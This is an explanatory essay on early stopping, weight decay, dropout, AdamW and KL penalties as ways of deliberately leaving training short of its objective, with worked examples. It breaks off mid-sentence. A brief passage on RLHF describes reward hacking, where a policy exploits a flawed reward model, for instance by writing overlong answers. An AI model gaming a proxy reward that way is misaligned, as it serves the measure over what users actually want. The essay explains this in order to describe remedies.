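# Early stopping, regularisation and KL penalties as deliberately incomplete optimisation

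## The training objective and the ways training falls short of it

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. The model contains adjustable numbers called weights, from a handful in a small model to hundreds of billions in a large language model. Engineers choose a loss, a formula that turns the model's mistakes on the examples into a single number, and a computer adjusts the weights to reduce that number. Textbooks therefore describe training as optimisation, the search for the weights that make the loss as small as possible. The training objective is the quantity that the learning algorithm is set to reduce, or to increase if it is a score.

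Engineers often deliberately leave a model short of the optimum of its stated objective, because the models tend to come out better. They halt training while the loss is still falling, add penalties that pull the weights away from the values that fit the examples best, and switch off random parts of the network during training. When they train a chatbot on human ratings, they often penalise it for drifting from the model they started with. A post on John D. Cook's blog, *something that bothers me about deep neural nets* (2017), compared the habit to commissioning a Renaissance-style painting and interrupting the painter half way to get an abstract one. According to the post, you might like the result, but you might do better to commission an abstract painting. If that is right, the problem is the choice of objective, and optimisation would be fine once someone wrote down the right one. A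 parallel idea in AI safety, mild optimisation, is that an AI system should pursue its goal without pushing it as far as possible.

### A curve through ten points

Bishop (2006), in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, explains the basic difficulty with ten points on a graph. Their heights come from a sine curve, $\sin(2\pi x)$, plus a little random noise. The model is a polynomial, $y = w_0 + w_1x + \dots + w_Mx^M$, and its weights are the coefficients. The loss adds up the squared vertical gaps between the curve and the points:

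$$J(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{10}\left(y(x_n, w) - t_n\right)^2$$

where $t_n$ is the height of point $n$. A cubic ($M=3$) misses most of the points slightly and follows the sine curve well. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten weights for ten points, so it can pass through every one of them, and its loss is exactly zero. No curve could score better. Between the points, though, it swings wildly up and down, with one coefficient below −1,000,000 and the next above +1,000,000, and its predictions for new values of $x$ are terrible. This is overfitting: the model has matched the accidents of its training examples, noise included, at the expense of examples it has not met. More data helps. With a hundred points, the same ninth-degree polynomial behaves far better.

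For polynomials, algebra gives the best weights directly. Neural networks offer no such formula, so engineers use gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and each step moves the weights a little way downhill:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla J(w_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. For example, suppose a single weight has loss $(w-3)^2$ and starts at $w=0$, with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope there is −6, so the first step moves the weight to 0.6. The second moves it to 1.08. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so the weight is at about 2.68 after ten steps and never quite reaches 3. Every run of gradient descent therefore needs a rule for when to stop, even if the only goal is to minimise the loss. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, a method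 called stochastic gradient descent. One full pass through the data is an epoch.

### Three things "the optimum" can mean

People use "optimum" to mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. It can mean the best value of the training objective, which is zero for the ninth-degree polynomial. It can mean the best performance on new data from the same source, which the sine curve itself would achieve. Or it can mean the model that best meets the true target, which is whatever the designers want from it.

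The empirical risk is the average loss on the training examples, and the risk is the expected loss over the whole population. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, plots toy versions of both against a single variable $x$. The risk is $x\cos(\pi x)$. The empirical risk adds a ripple, $0.2\cos(5\pi x)$, because a finite sample gives a less smooth curve than the population does. The ripple shifts the lowest point from about $x=1.1$ to about $x=1.0$. An algorithm that minimises the empirical risk perfectly, however quickly, therefore misses the minimum of the risk.

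A different gap lies between performance on new data and what the designers want. Someone who builds an image classifier usually cares about the share of images it gets wrong. This share moves in jumps as the weights change, so it has no useful slope, and training relies on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, such as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in the chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models* of their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), point out that the surrogate can be the better thing to train on. The share of errors on new images often continues to fall long after the share on the training images has reached zero, because further reductions in the surrogate loss push the classes further apart. So a mismatch between the training objective and the true target is not always a reason to optimise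 less. The mismatch is harder to manage for a chatbot, because the designers want answers that people really prefer and nobody has a formula for that.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

How much does it matter if training stops before the minimum? Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), answered by splitting up the error of a trained model. They start from $f^*$, the best possible predictor, and measure how much worse the trained model does on new data. Writing $E(f)$ for the expected loss of a predictor $f$ on new data, they split the excess into three parts, each averaged over the random choice of training set:

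$$\underbrace{E(f^*_F)-E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} \;+\; \underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}} \;+\; \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Suppose the engineer has decided to fit cubics. No cubic is exactly a sine curve, and the shortfall of the best cubic, $f^*_F$, is the approximation error. The engineer cannot find that cubic from ten noisy points, but can find the cubic $f_n$ that fits the points best. The resulting loss in accuracy is the estimation error. If the algorithm stops early and returns a different cubic, $\tilde f_n$, its difference from $f_n$ is the optimisation error. A richer family of curves lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error. More data lowers the estimation error.

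Bottou and Bousquet argue that because the training loss only estimates the loss on new data, there is little point in minimising it to many decimal places. In their simplest bound, the estimation and optimisation errors add up to at most a constant times $\rho + \sqrt{d/n}$, where $\rho$ is how far above its minimum the training loss may remain, $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ is the number of examples. With 100 weights and 10,000 examples, the square root is 0.1, so cutting $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers $\rho + \sqrt{d/n}$ only from 0.11 to about 0.10.

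That precision takes computing time, and when time is the scarce resource, the engineer could have used it to process more examples. Ordinary gradient descent processes all $n$ examples at every step. Stochastic gradient descent, in the version they analyse, uses one. It is a much worse optimiser, because the number of steps it needs grows like $1/\rho$, against $\log(1/\rho)$ for the ordinary method. For $\rho = 0.001$, that is 1,000 steps against 7, ignoring constants. But because each step uses only one example, the leading term of its total running time does not depend on the size of the dataset, and on large problems it reaches a given error on new data sooner. The proofs assume a convex loss (one with a single valley) and models that are linear in their weights, and they compare upper bounds, so they are only a guide for neural networks.

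On this argument, finishing the optimisation wastes computing time. Overfitting is a stronger reason to leave it unfinished, and the same formula allows for it. The optimisation error compares the unfinished model with $f_n$ on new data, but $f_n$ is the best model only on the training data. The difference can therefore be negative, which means that finishing the optimisation would make the model worse on new data even if computing time were unlimited.

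### Training that halts on a slope

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville write in *Optimization for Training Deep Models* that in pure optimisation, minimising the function is the goal in itself, and an algorithm has converged when the gradient becomes very small. In machine learning, practitioners reduce one quantity, the surrogate loss, in the hope of improving another. Training usually stops when a check, typically on data held out from training, indicates that overfitting has begun, rather than at a local minimum, where every small move would raise the loss. The surrogate loss often "still has large derivatives" when training stops. In one of the book's examples, a network for detecting objects in images, the size of the gradient grew throughout training while the error on held-out images fell to a low level.

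Overfitting depends on reusing data. As long as no example repeats, each batch is a fresh sample from the population, and the gradient computed from it is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on new data. Large language models have mostly learned in this way, from something close to a single pass over a huge collection of text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, adapted the three-part split to this case. For a model with $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens (words or pieces of words) they fitted

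$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant is the loss that remains because language itself is unpredictable, and the middle term is the loss added by the model's finite size. The last term combines the loss from having finite data with the loss from making only one pass over it. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that they never obtain the model that minimises the loss on the training data, because one pass is not enough to find it.

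Training in a single pass over the data is becoming harder. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computing power spent on training language models grows fourfold, which pushes developers towards repeating their data. When they trained models of 300 million weights for many passes over 200 million tokens, the loss on held-out text first fell and then rose, which is overfitting of the kind seen in the wiggly polynomial. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on repeated data and added an overfitting term to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. In its simplest version, the term is proportional to the number of repeat passes times the ratio of weights to distinct tokens, so large models trained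 on small datasets overfit most. Their fuller fits indicate that each further pass does more damage than the one before.

### When the objective is a learned score

A chatbot's training usually has a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model is trained to increase a score and has no correct answers to copy. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. For a language model, that probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the tokens before it.

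The score comes from a reward model, a second network that rates responses. To build one, developers sample pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. In the standard recipe, described in *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025), the reward model gives each response a number $r$ and is trained to score the preferred response in each pair higher. The recipe treats $\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ as the probability that a person would make the choice they made, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards responses with high scores. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) formalises the difficulty that developers would like to maximise a true reward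 but have no access to it, so they maximise a proxy.

The problem that can arise when training optimises an imperfect measure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who gave the core idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overfitting is closely related but has a different remedy. More examples from the same source shrink the gap between performance on training data and performance on new data. But if a reward model overrates long answers, training the policy on more prompts will just reinforce its tendency to write them.

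To limit this, developers need a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model, which they call the reference policy. They use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The sum runs over all responses $y$, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose only two answers are possible, the reference policy gives each 50%, and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$ nats. If the trained policy always gave the same answer, the divergence would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. It would rise to $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ if the reference policy gave that answer only a 1% chance, and it would be infinite if the reference policy never gave that answer. The order of the two policies matters, since swapping them in the 90–10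 example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37.

### Four ways of falling short

*Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*, defines regularisation as changes that aim to reduce error on new data, even if error on the training data increases. The simplest method is early stopping, which leaves the objective unchanged but ends training before the objective is fully minimised, usually when performance on held-out data gets worse.

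Adding a penalty changes the objective from the loss $J(w)$ to $J(w) + \alpha\,\Omega(w)$, where $\Omega$ measures some property that the engineer wants to discourage and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, is equivalent to a penalty on their squared size. Training could reach the minimum of the penalised objective and still leave $J$ above its own minimum. Whether to call that incomplete optimisation of $J$ or complete optimisation of something else is more than a question of wording.

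Engineers can also add noise to training. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that randomly masking the training text helps even when weight decay is already strong. Small batches are noisy too, because each gives only a rough estimate of the gradient. If this noise makes training favour some solutions over others, the effect is called implicit regularisation, because it comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the objective. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville wrote that error on new data is often lowest with a batch of a single example. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on a billion tokens and found that smaller batches helped only up to a point. Of the batch sizes tested, around 64 sequences did best, well below the usual 512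 or more, and Min thinks gradient noise is the likely reason. With 16 sequences per batch, a model of 1.5 billion weights took more steps and reached a lower training loss, but did worse on held-out text.

Finally, engineers can keep the model close to a reference. Weight decay does this in a sense by pulling the weights toward zero, and *Regularization for Deep Learning* notes that any other point would also work, and would work better the closer it was to the right answer. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the starting model as the reference and penalises changes in the probabilities of responses, regardless of how the weights change. Some developers now leave this penalty out, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo among them.

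## Early stopping

Engineers who stop training early usually choose the moment by watching the model's error on held-out examples, known as the validation set. (Many runs of large models also end before the loss levels off, but only because the computing budget has run out.)

### The procedure

Prechelt's *Early Stopping* describes the basic version in four steps. The engineer splits the examples into a training set and a validation set, for instance in a 2-to-1 ratio. The model trains only on the training set, and every few epochs the engineer measures its error on the validation set. Training ends as soon as that error is higher than at the previous check. The engineer then keeps the weights from the previous check.

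Real validation curves are too jagged for this rule. One of Prechelt's networks, trained to classify glass samples, went through 16 dips in validation error before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The first deep dip came at epoch 45 and the lowest at epoch 205. Continuing to epoch 400 took about seven times as long as stopping soon after the first deep dip, and lowered the validation error by 1.1%.

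Practitioners therefore keep training for a while after the validation error first rises. One of Prechelt's rules stops only after the error has risen several checks in a row. Modern software usually counts the checks since the best score so far and stops when the count reaches a limit called the patience. Suppose the validation error at successive checks is 10.0, 9.6, 9.7, 9.4, 9.5, 9.6 and 9.7. The basic rule stops at the third check and returns the model that scored 9.6. With a patience of three, training runs to the seventh check and returns the model that scored 9.4. The program only has to store one extra copy of the weights, from the best check so far.

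Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules over 1,296 training runs on 12 problems. The slowest rules gave about 4% lower error on new data than the fastest, but took about four times as long. Even the fastest rules matched the best result of the run about 60% of the time. A validation set is a guide to future data only if it resembles that data. The rules based only on how far the validation error had risen did badly on one dataset, which Prechelt had split by date instead of at random.

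### From inverse problems to neural networks

Early stopping predates its use in neural networks. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) traces it to a 1974 article by Otto Neall Strand on ill-posed inverse problems. These problems involve working back from an effect to its cause when small errors in the data can ruin the answer. Sharpening a blurred photograph is a typical example. Blur almost wipes out fine detail, so restoring it means amplifying a faint trace along with the camera's noise.

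A standard method for such problems, the Landweber iteration, is gradient descent on the squared mismatch between the data and what the current guess would produce. For the photograph, it starts with a blank image, then repeatedly blurs its current guess, compares the result with the photograph and corrects the guess. Broad shapes appear early. Fine detail and amplified noise come later, so it helps to stop in between. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) describes a common rule, the discrepancy principle, which is to stop once the remaining mismatch is about as large as the noise. The rule needs an estimate of the noise but no validation set.

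Researchers training neural networks arrived at early stopping by experiment. In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets* (1989), Morgan and Bourlard trained networks to sort 64 noisy points into 16 classes. Their largest network had about ten times as many weights as there were numbers in the data. After 5,000 passes, it correctly classified 47% of the training points and 40.5% of new points. After 10,000 passes, it correctly classified 91% of the training points but only 28.1% of new ones. In a second experiment, on recorded German speech, they stopped training when performance on separate data stopped improving. Network size then mattered much less, and a network with ten times as many weights as the best one was only 3.1 percentage points less accurate.

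Three years later Finnoff, Hergert and Zimmermann, in *Extended Regularization Methods for Nonconvergent Model Selection*, still called stopped training "a true innovation" of the field, in contrast to techniques that corresponded to established statistical methods. Stopped training soon turned out to correspond to one too. Sjöberg and Ljung (1995), in *Overtraining, Regularization and Searching for a Minimum, with Application to Neural Networks*, argued that stopping a minimisation early has roughly the same properties as adding a penalty on the weights. According to Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, Sjöberg and Ljung related the number of training steps to the number of weights the model effectively uses, and called early stopping implicit regularisation.

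### The link to ridge regression

The correspondence is easiest to see in linear regression, where the model's prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs and the loss is the average squared error. This loss is shaped like a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others. If we measure the weights along the bowl's axes, we can treat each axis separately. Along an axis with curvature $s$, the loss is a constant plus $\tfrac{s}{2}(b-\hat b)^2$, where $b$ is the current coefficient and $\hat b$ is the value that best fits the training data.

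Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its time $t$ corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The coefficient moves at a speed equal to the slope, so starting from zero,

$$\frac{db}{dt} = s(\hat b - b), \qquad b(t) = \left(1-e^{-st}\right)\hat b$$

Ridge regression instead adds a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}b^2$ and goes all the way to the minimum of the sum. (The penalty is the one that weight decay applies under plain gradient descent.) Setting the slope to zero gives

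$$s(b-\hat b) + \lambda b = 0, \qquad b = \frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,\hat b$$

Both methods recover a fraction of $\hat b$ that depends on the curvature. When $s$ is small, the fractions are roughly $st$ and $s/\lambda$, which suggests matching the two by setting $\lambda = 1/t$. At $t=1$ they compare as follows:

| Curvature $s$ | Fraction recovered by stopping at $t=1$ | Fraction recovered by ridge with $\lambda=1$ | Penalty that would reproduce stopping |
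|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.95 |

The last column comes from a result of Ali and colleagues. A separate ridge penalty of $s/(e^{st}-1)$ on each axis reproduces early stopping exactly, though no single penalty for all axes does. Early stopping is therefore a ridge regression that penalises steep directions less. Sonthalia and colleagues extended this to gradient descent with finite steps and almost any schedule of learning rates. The matching penalties depend on both the training inputs and the stopping time.

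Leaving the shallow directions unlearned is useful because their estimates are the noisiest. The curvature along an axis measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. Big houses have more of both, so the houses vary a lot in overall size but little in number of rooms for a given area. This makes the effect of an extra room hard to estimate. If the noise in each price has variance $\sigma^2$ and there are $n$ houses, the noise in $\hat b$ has variance $\sigma^2/(ns)$, so it is forty times as large at $s=0.1$ as at $s=4$.

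For a numerical example, take just these two directions, with a true coefficient of 1 in each and $\sigma^2/n = 0.2$. The expected squared error after time $t$ is, for each direction,

$$e^{-2st} + \frac{0.2}{s}\left(1-e^{-st}\right)^2$$

The first term is the error from signal the model has not yet learned, and the second is the error from noise it has learned. Training to the end gives an error of 0.05 in the steep direction and 2 in the shallow one. In the shallow direction, not training at all would have been better, with an error of 1. Stopping at $t=4$ leaves the error in the steep direction at 0.05 and reduces the error in the shallow one to 0.67, so the total falls from 2.05 to 0.72.

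This depends on which directions contain the signal. If the true coefficient in the shallow direction were 10 instead of 1, the noise would be small by comparison, and stopping at $t=4$ would leave much of the signal unlearned.

### How close the two methods are

Ali and colleagues measured closeness by estimation risk, the expected squared distance between the fitted coefficients and the true ones. They proved that the risk of gradient flow at time $t$ is at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with $\lambda = 1/t$. The proof compares the two methods one direction at a time. Early stopping never leaves more of the signal unlearned than ridge does, because $e^{-st} \le 1/(1+st)$. It fits more noise, since it recovers a larger fraction of $\hat b$, but that fraction is at most 1.2985 times the ridge fraction. The variance of the noise grows with the square of the fraction, so it is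 at most $1.2985^2 \approx 1.69$ times the variance under ridge.

The bound holds at every stopping time, for any set of inputs and any true coefficients. It requires a linear true relationship, uncorrelated noise with the same variance for every example, and training that starts from zero. For predictions on new inputs, the bound has been proved only on average over true coefficients that are equally likely to point in any direction. Under the same assumption, if both methods use their best settings, the risk of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the ratio at the best settings was 1.0036.

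The two-direction example shows why ridge does slightly better than early stopping here. The best fraction of $\hat b$ to keep is 95% in the steep direction and a third in the shallow one. A ridge penalty of 0.2 achieves both, for a total error of 0.714. The ideal stopping times are about 0.8 for the steep direction and 4.1 for the shallow one, but a single run can stop at only one time, so early stopping has a slightly higher total error of 0.717.

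Ridge loses this advantage when the signal is concentrated in the steep directions. If the shallow direction's true coefficient is zero, the best ridge penalty gives a total error of 0.087 and the best stopping time gives 0.056, because a penalty strong enough to suppress the shallow direction also shrinks the steep one. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) concludes that implicit regularisation dominates explicit regularisation in linear regression. Early stopping also takes less computation to tune, since one run passes through every stopping time, while each new ridge penalty needs a new fit.

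Similar results hold for some variants of gradient descent. With momentum, a common variant, each step carries over part of the previous one. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, matched it to ridge with $\lambda = 2/t^2$ and showed that its risk is at most 1.54 times that of ridge, or between 1 and 1.035 times at the best settings. For training on small random batches, Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani (2020), in *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares*, derived a bound that depends on the batch size and learning rate. In a numerical example, the best stopping time gave 1.0032 times the risk of the best ridge fit, in less computing time.

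Changing the model can change which penalty early stopping resembles. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, studied a toy network whose predictions are still linear in the inputs, but whose coefficients are each a product of trained weights. When training starts from small weights, it closely follows the solutions of the lasso, a method that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Training time again acts as an inverse penalty. The match is exact under one condition on the lasso solutions and approximate otherwise. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) links a broader family of algorithms to other penalties, but its inequalities are less tight.

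Nobody has a comparable theorem for deep networks. The curvature of a deep network's loss changes as the weights move, so there are no fixed axes along which to do the calculation. Sonthalia and colleagues note that a network's training sometimes stays close to that of a linear model, such as when the random starting weights are large, but they describe learning in several layers together as a significant open problem. The ridge comparison is a reasonable guide to why stopping helps a deep network, but it does not establish the size of the benefit or which penalty, if any, the stopped network minimises.

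### When stopping gains nothing, and when it gains a lot

If early stopping works by shrinking noisy coefficients, it should not help when something else has already shrunk them enough. Sonthalia and colleagues proved that, in linear regression, early stopping brings no benefit on average once the ridge penalty reaches the value that would be best for a model trained to the end. In the two-direction example, that value is 0.2, and stopping a ridge fit with that penalty early would only shrink its coefficients too far. Sonthalia and colleagues tested the prediction on images of handwritten digits, using artificial target values so that they knew the true coefficients. The error on new data generally fell and then rose with no penalty or half the best penalty, but it fell throughout training with one and a half times the best penalty.

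A learning rate that shrinks quickly can also make early stopping pointless, because the schedule itself stops the training. If the rate starts at 0.1 and halves at every step, the steps add up to a time of no more than 0.2, however long the run.

Plentiful data has a similar effect. *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, a 1995 paper by Amari, Murata and colleagues, analysed, in the limit of many examples, networks that can represent the true relationship exactly. Even stopping at the perfect moment would help only as much as removing half a weight from the network, which is negligible for a network with a hundred. Finding that moment in practice requires setting aside training examples, which loses more than the stopping gains. In their simulations with 108 weights, training to the end on all the data was best when there were more than about 30 examples per weight. Below that, early stopping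 helped substantially. In 1997 Amari and colleagues warned that when there are only about as many examples as weights, setting some aside itself does harm, and they recommended other methods, such as an explicit penalty.

Early stopping made a large difference in adversarial training, which aims to protect image classifiers against tiny alterations chosen to fool them. At each step, the algorithm searches for the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the model on the altered version. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that the standard method overfitted. On CIFAR-10, a common collection of small photographs, the error on altered test images dropped to about 43% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to about 51% by the end of training. Keeping the earlier model matched the gains of almost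 all the improved algorithms published since the original method. None of the other remedies they tried, including penalties and extra variation in the training images, did significantly better on its own.

That last finding does not hold in general. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that varying the training images helped a great deal when they also averaged the model's weights over training. Later work added millions of computer-generated images. These results suggest that adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training, and that early stopping was partly making up for the shortage.

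### Overfitting the validation set

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation error is itself a small optimisation, and it can overfit the validation set. Suppose 16 models all have a true error rate of 10%, and each measurement has independent random noise with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The lowest of the 16 measurements will be about 9.1% on average, so the engineer would report an improvement that does not exist. Checkpoints from one run make similar mistakes on the same validation examples, so the effect within a run is smaller. The effect grows when engineers use the same validation set to compare many runs with different settings.

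Sjöberg and Ljung pointed out that engineers who rely extensively on validation-based stopping may end up with an unregularised fit to all the data, training and validation sets together. The validation examples have then in effect become training examples, and nothing remains to indicate when to stop.

The usual safeguard is a third set of examples that plays no part in any decision. Morgan and Bourlard tried this in their speech experiments and found no significant difference in accuracy between the data they used for stopping and the untouched data. They had tens of thousands of examples and made few decisions with them. The risk is greater with a small validation set. For a network with 100 weights, Amari and colleagues calculated that the best share to hold out is only about 7%. With 1,000 examples that is 70, and an error rate of 10% measured on 70 examples has a standard deviation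 of 3.6 percentage points. Their split is the best for deciding once when to stop, but a set that small would be a poor basis for choosing among dozens of models.

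## Weight decay and dropout

Early stopping needs held-out examples to determine when to stop training. Weight decay and dropout act at every step, with a strength that engineers set in advance. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) easily found settings that made early stopping unnecessary in an experiment on handwritten digits. They then returned the held-out examples to the training set and trained for a million updates.

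### The penalty on large weights

Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to the penalty on squared weights described earlier, known as an L2 penalty:

$$\tilde J(w) = J(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

The slope of the penalty with respect to $w_j$ is $\lambda w_j$, so a step of gradient descent on the penalised objective is

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\nabla J(w_t)$$

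With weight decay, each step shrinks every weight by the fraction $\eta\lambda$ and also takes the usual gradient step. For the loss $(w-3)^2$ with $\lambda=1$, the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel when $2(w-3)+w=0$, so training settles at $w=2$. This minimises the penalised objective but leaves the original loss at 1 instead of 0.

In linear regression, a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the best-fitting coefficient along an axis with curvature $s$. Statisticians add up these fractions to measure how many weights the data effectively determine. For three axes with curvatures 4, 1 and 0.1 and $\lambda=1$, the total is $0.80+0.50+0.09$, or about 1.4 weights instead of 3.

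The penalty also has a reading in terms of probability. Suppose the engineer believes, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the probability of the data given the weights. For linear regression with $n$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable weights are those that minimise

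$$J(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2n\tau^2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

where $J$ is half the average squared error. This is the penalised objective with $\lambda = \sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$. In the earlier example with two directions, $\sigma^2/n$ was 0.2 and both true coefficients were 1. A prior variance of 1 gives $\lambda=0.2$, which was the best ridge penalty there. The formula also implies that the penalty should fade as data accumulate, so that ten times the examples call for a tenth of the penalty. For neural networks, engineers usually choose $\lambda$ by trial on held-out data and not from any belief about the weights.

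### Decay under Adam

Developers train most language models with Adam or one of its variants, which adjust the step for each weight separately. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the gradient's typical recent size. Weights with steady gradients of 10 and 0.1 therefore both move by roughly $\eta$ per step.

This division makes the L2 penalty shrink weights unevenly. Suppose both weights equal 1 and $\lambda=0.01$, so the penalty adds 0.01 to each gradient. After Adam's division, this contributes about $0.001\eta$ to the first weight's step and $0.1\eta$ to the second's. The penalty shrinks the second weight roughly a hundred times as fast, only because the loss is less sensitive to it.

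Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that common software libraries applied the penalty in this way and called it weight decay. They proposed AdamW, which runs Adam on the original loss alone and shrinks all the weights by the same fraction in a separate operation:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

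Here $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are the running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On image classification, AdamW cut the error on new images by about 15% relative to Adam with an L2 penalty. The best decay setting also depended less on the learning rate with AdamW.

AdamW is not gradient descent on the L2-penalised loss. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that when an optimiser scales the gradients of different weights differently, no L2 coefficient reproduces the steps of decoupled decay. If Adam's divisors were fixed numbers $s_j$, AdamW would follow rescaled gradients of

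$$J(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j s_j w_j^2$$

which penalises weights with large gradients more heavily. But Adam's divisors change at every step, so this penalty would change too. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), the equivalence already fails for stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

We only partly know what AdamW minimises instead. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) explains what several optimisers minimise under weight decay. The easiest to follow is Lion, which uses only the sign of an averaged gradient. Its gradient step moves each weight by exactly $\eta$, while decay pulls the weight back towards zero by $\eta\lambda|w|$, so the two balance at $|w|=1/\lambda$. If Lion converges, it minimises the original loss while keeping every weight between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$, without penalising their size within those limits.

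The difference shows up on the loss $(w-3)^2$:

| Decay setting | Plain gradient descent settles at | Lion settles at |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0.1$ | 2.86 | 3 (limit of 10) |
| $\lambda=1$ | 2 | 1 (limit of 1) |

A similar analysis suggests that AdamW has the same limits as Lion. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) shows that if AdamW converges, it converges to a point that meets the standard optimality conditions for this constrained problem. Chen and colleagues note that their own method cannot establish that AdamW converges.

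They also proposed a variant that leaves the original objective unchanged. It applies decay only to weights that the optimiser's step is pushing towards zero, so decay never works against the gradient step. On $(w-3)^2$, a weight that starts at zero ends at 3 for any value of $\lambda$. A large network usually has many connected solutions with equally low loss, and in their analysis the variant moves along these towards smaller weights until it can no longer shrink all the weights simultaneously. In language models with 338 million to about 2 billion weights, it generally reached a lower loss on held-out text than ordinary decay did. This suggests that decay can help without moving the minimum of the objective. However, the guarantee concerns where training would end if it ran to convergence, and language-model runs usually stop well before that.

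### Decay as a control on step size

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network to a standard size. If all the weights in the layer before one of these double, the normalisation cancels the doubling and the predictions stay the same, so shrinking such weights cannot make the model simpler. The penalised objective has no minimum in this case, because the weights can be halved forever, and each halving leaves the loss unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter.

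The size of the weights still affects how quickly they change direction. A sideways step of length 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 1 by about 6 degrees, but one of length 10 by only about 0.6 degrees. For optimisers like Adam, researchers define the effective learning rate as the learning rate divided by the length of the weight vector.

Weight decay controls this ratio by controlling the length. Consider a layer with $N$ weights under AdamW. Each gradient step has a length of roughly $\eta\sqrt N$ and is mostly at right angles to the existing weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem it adds about $\eta^2N$ to their squared length. Decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|W\|^2$. When the two balance,

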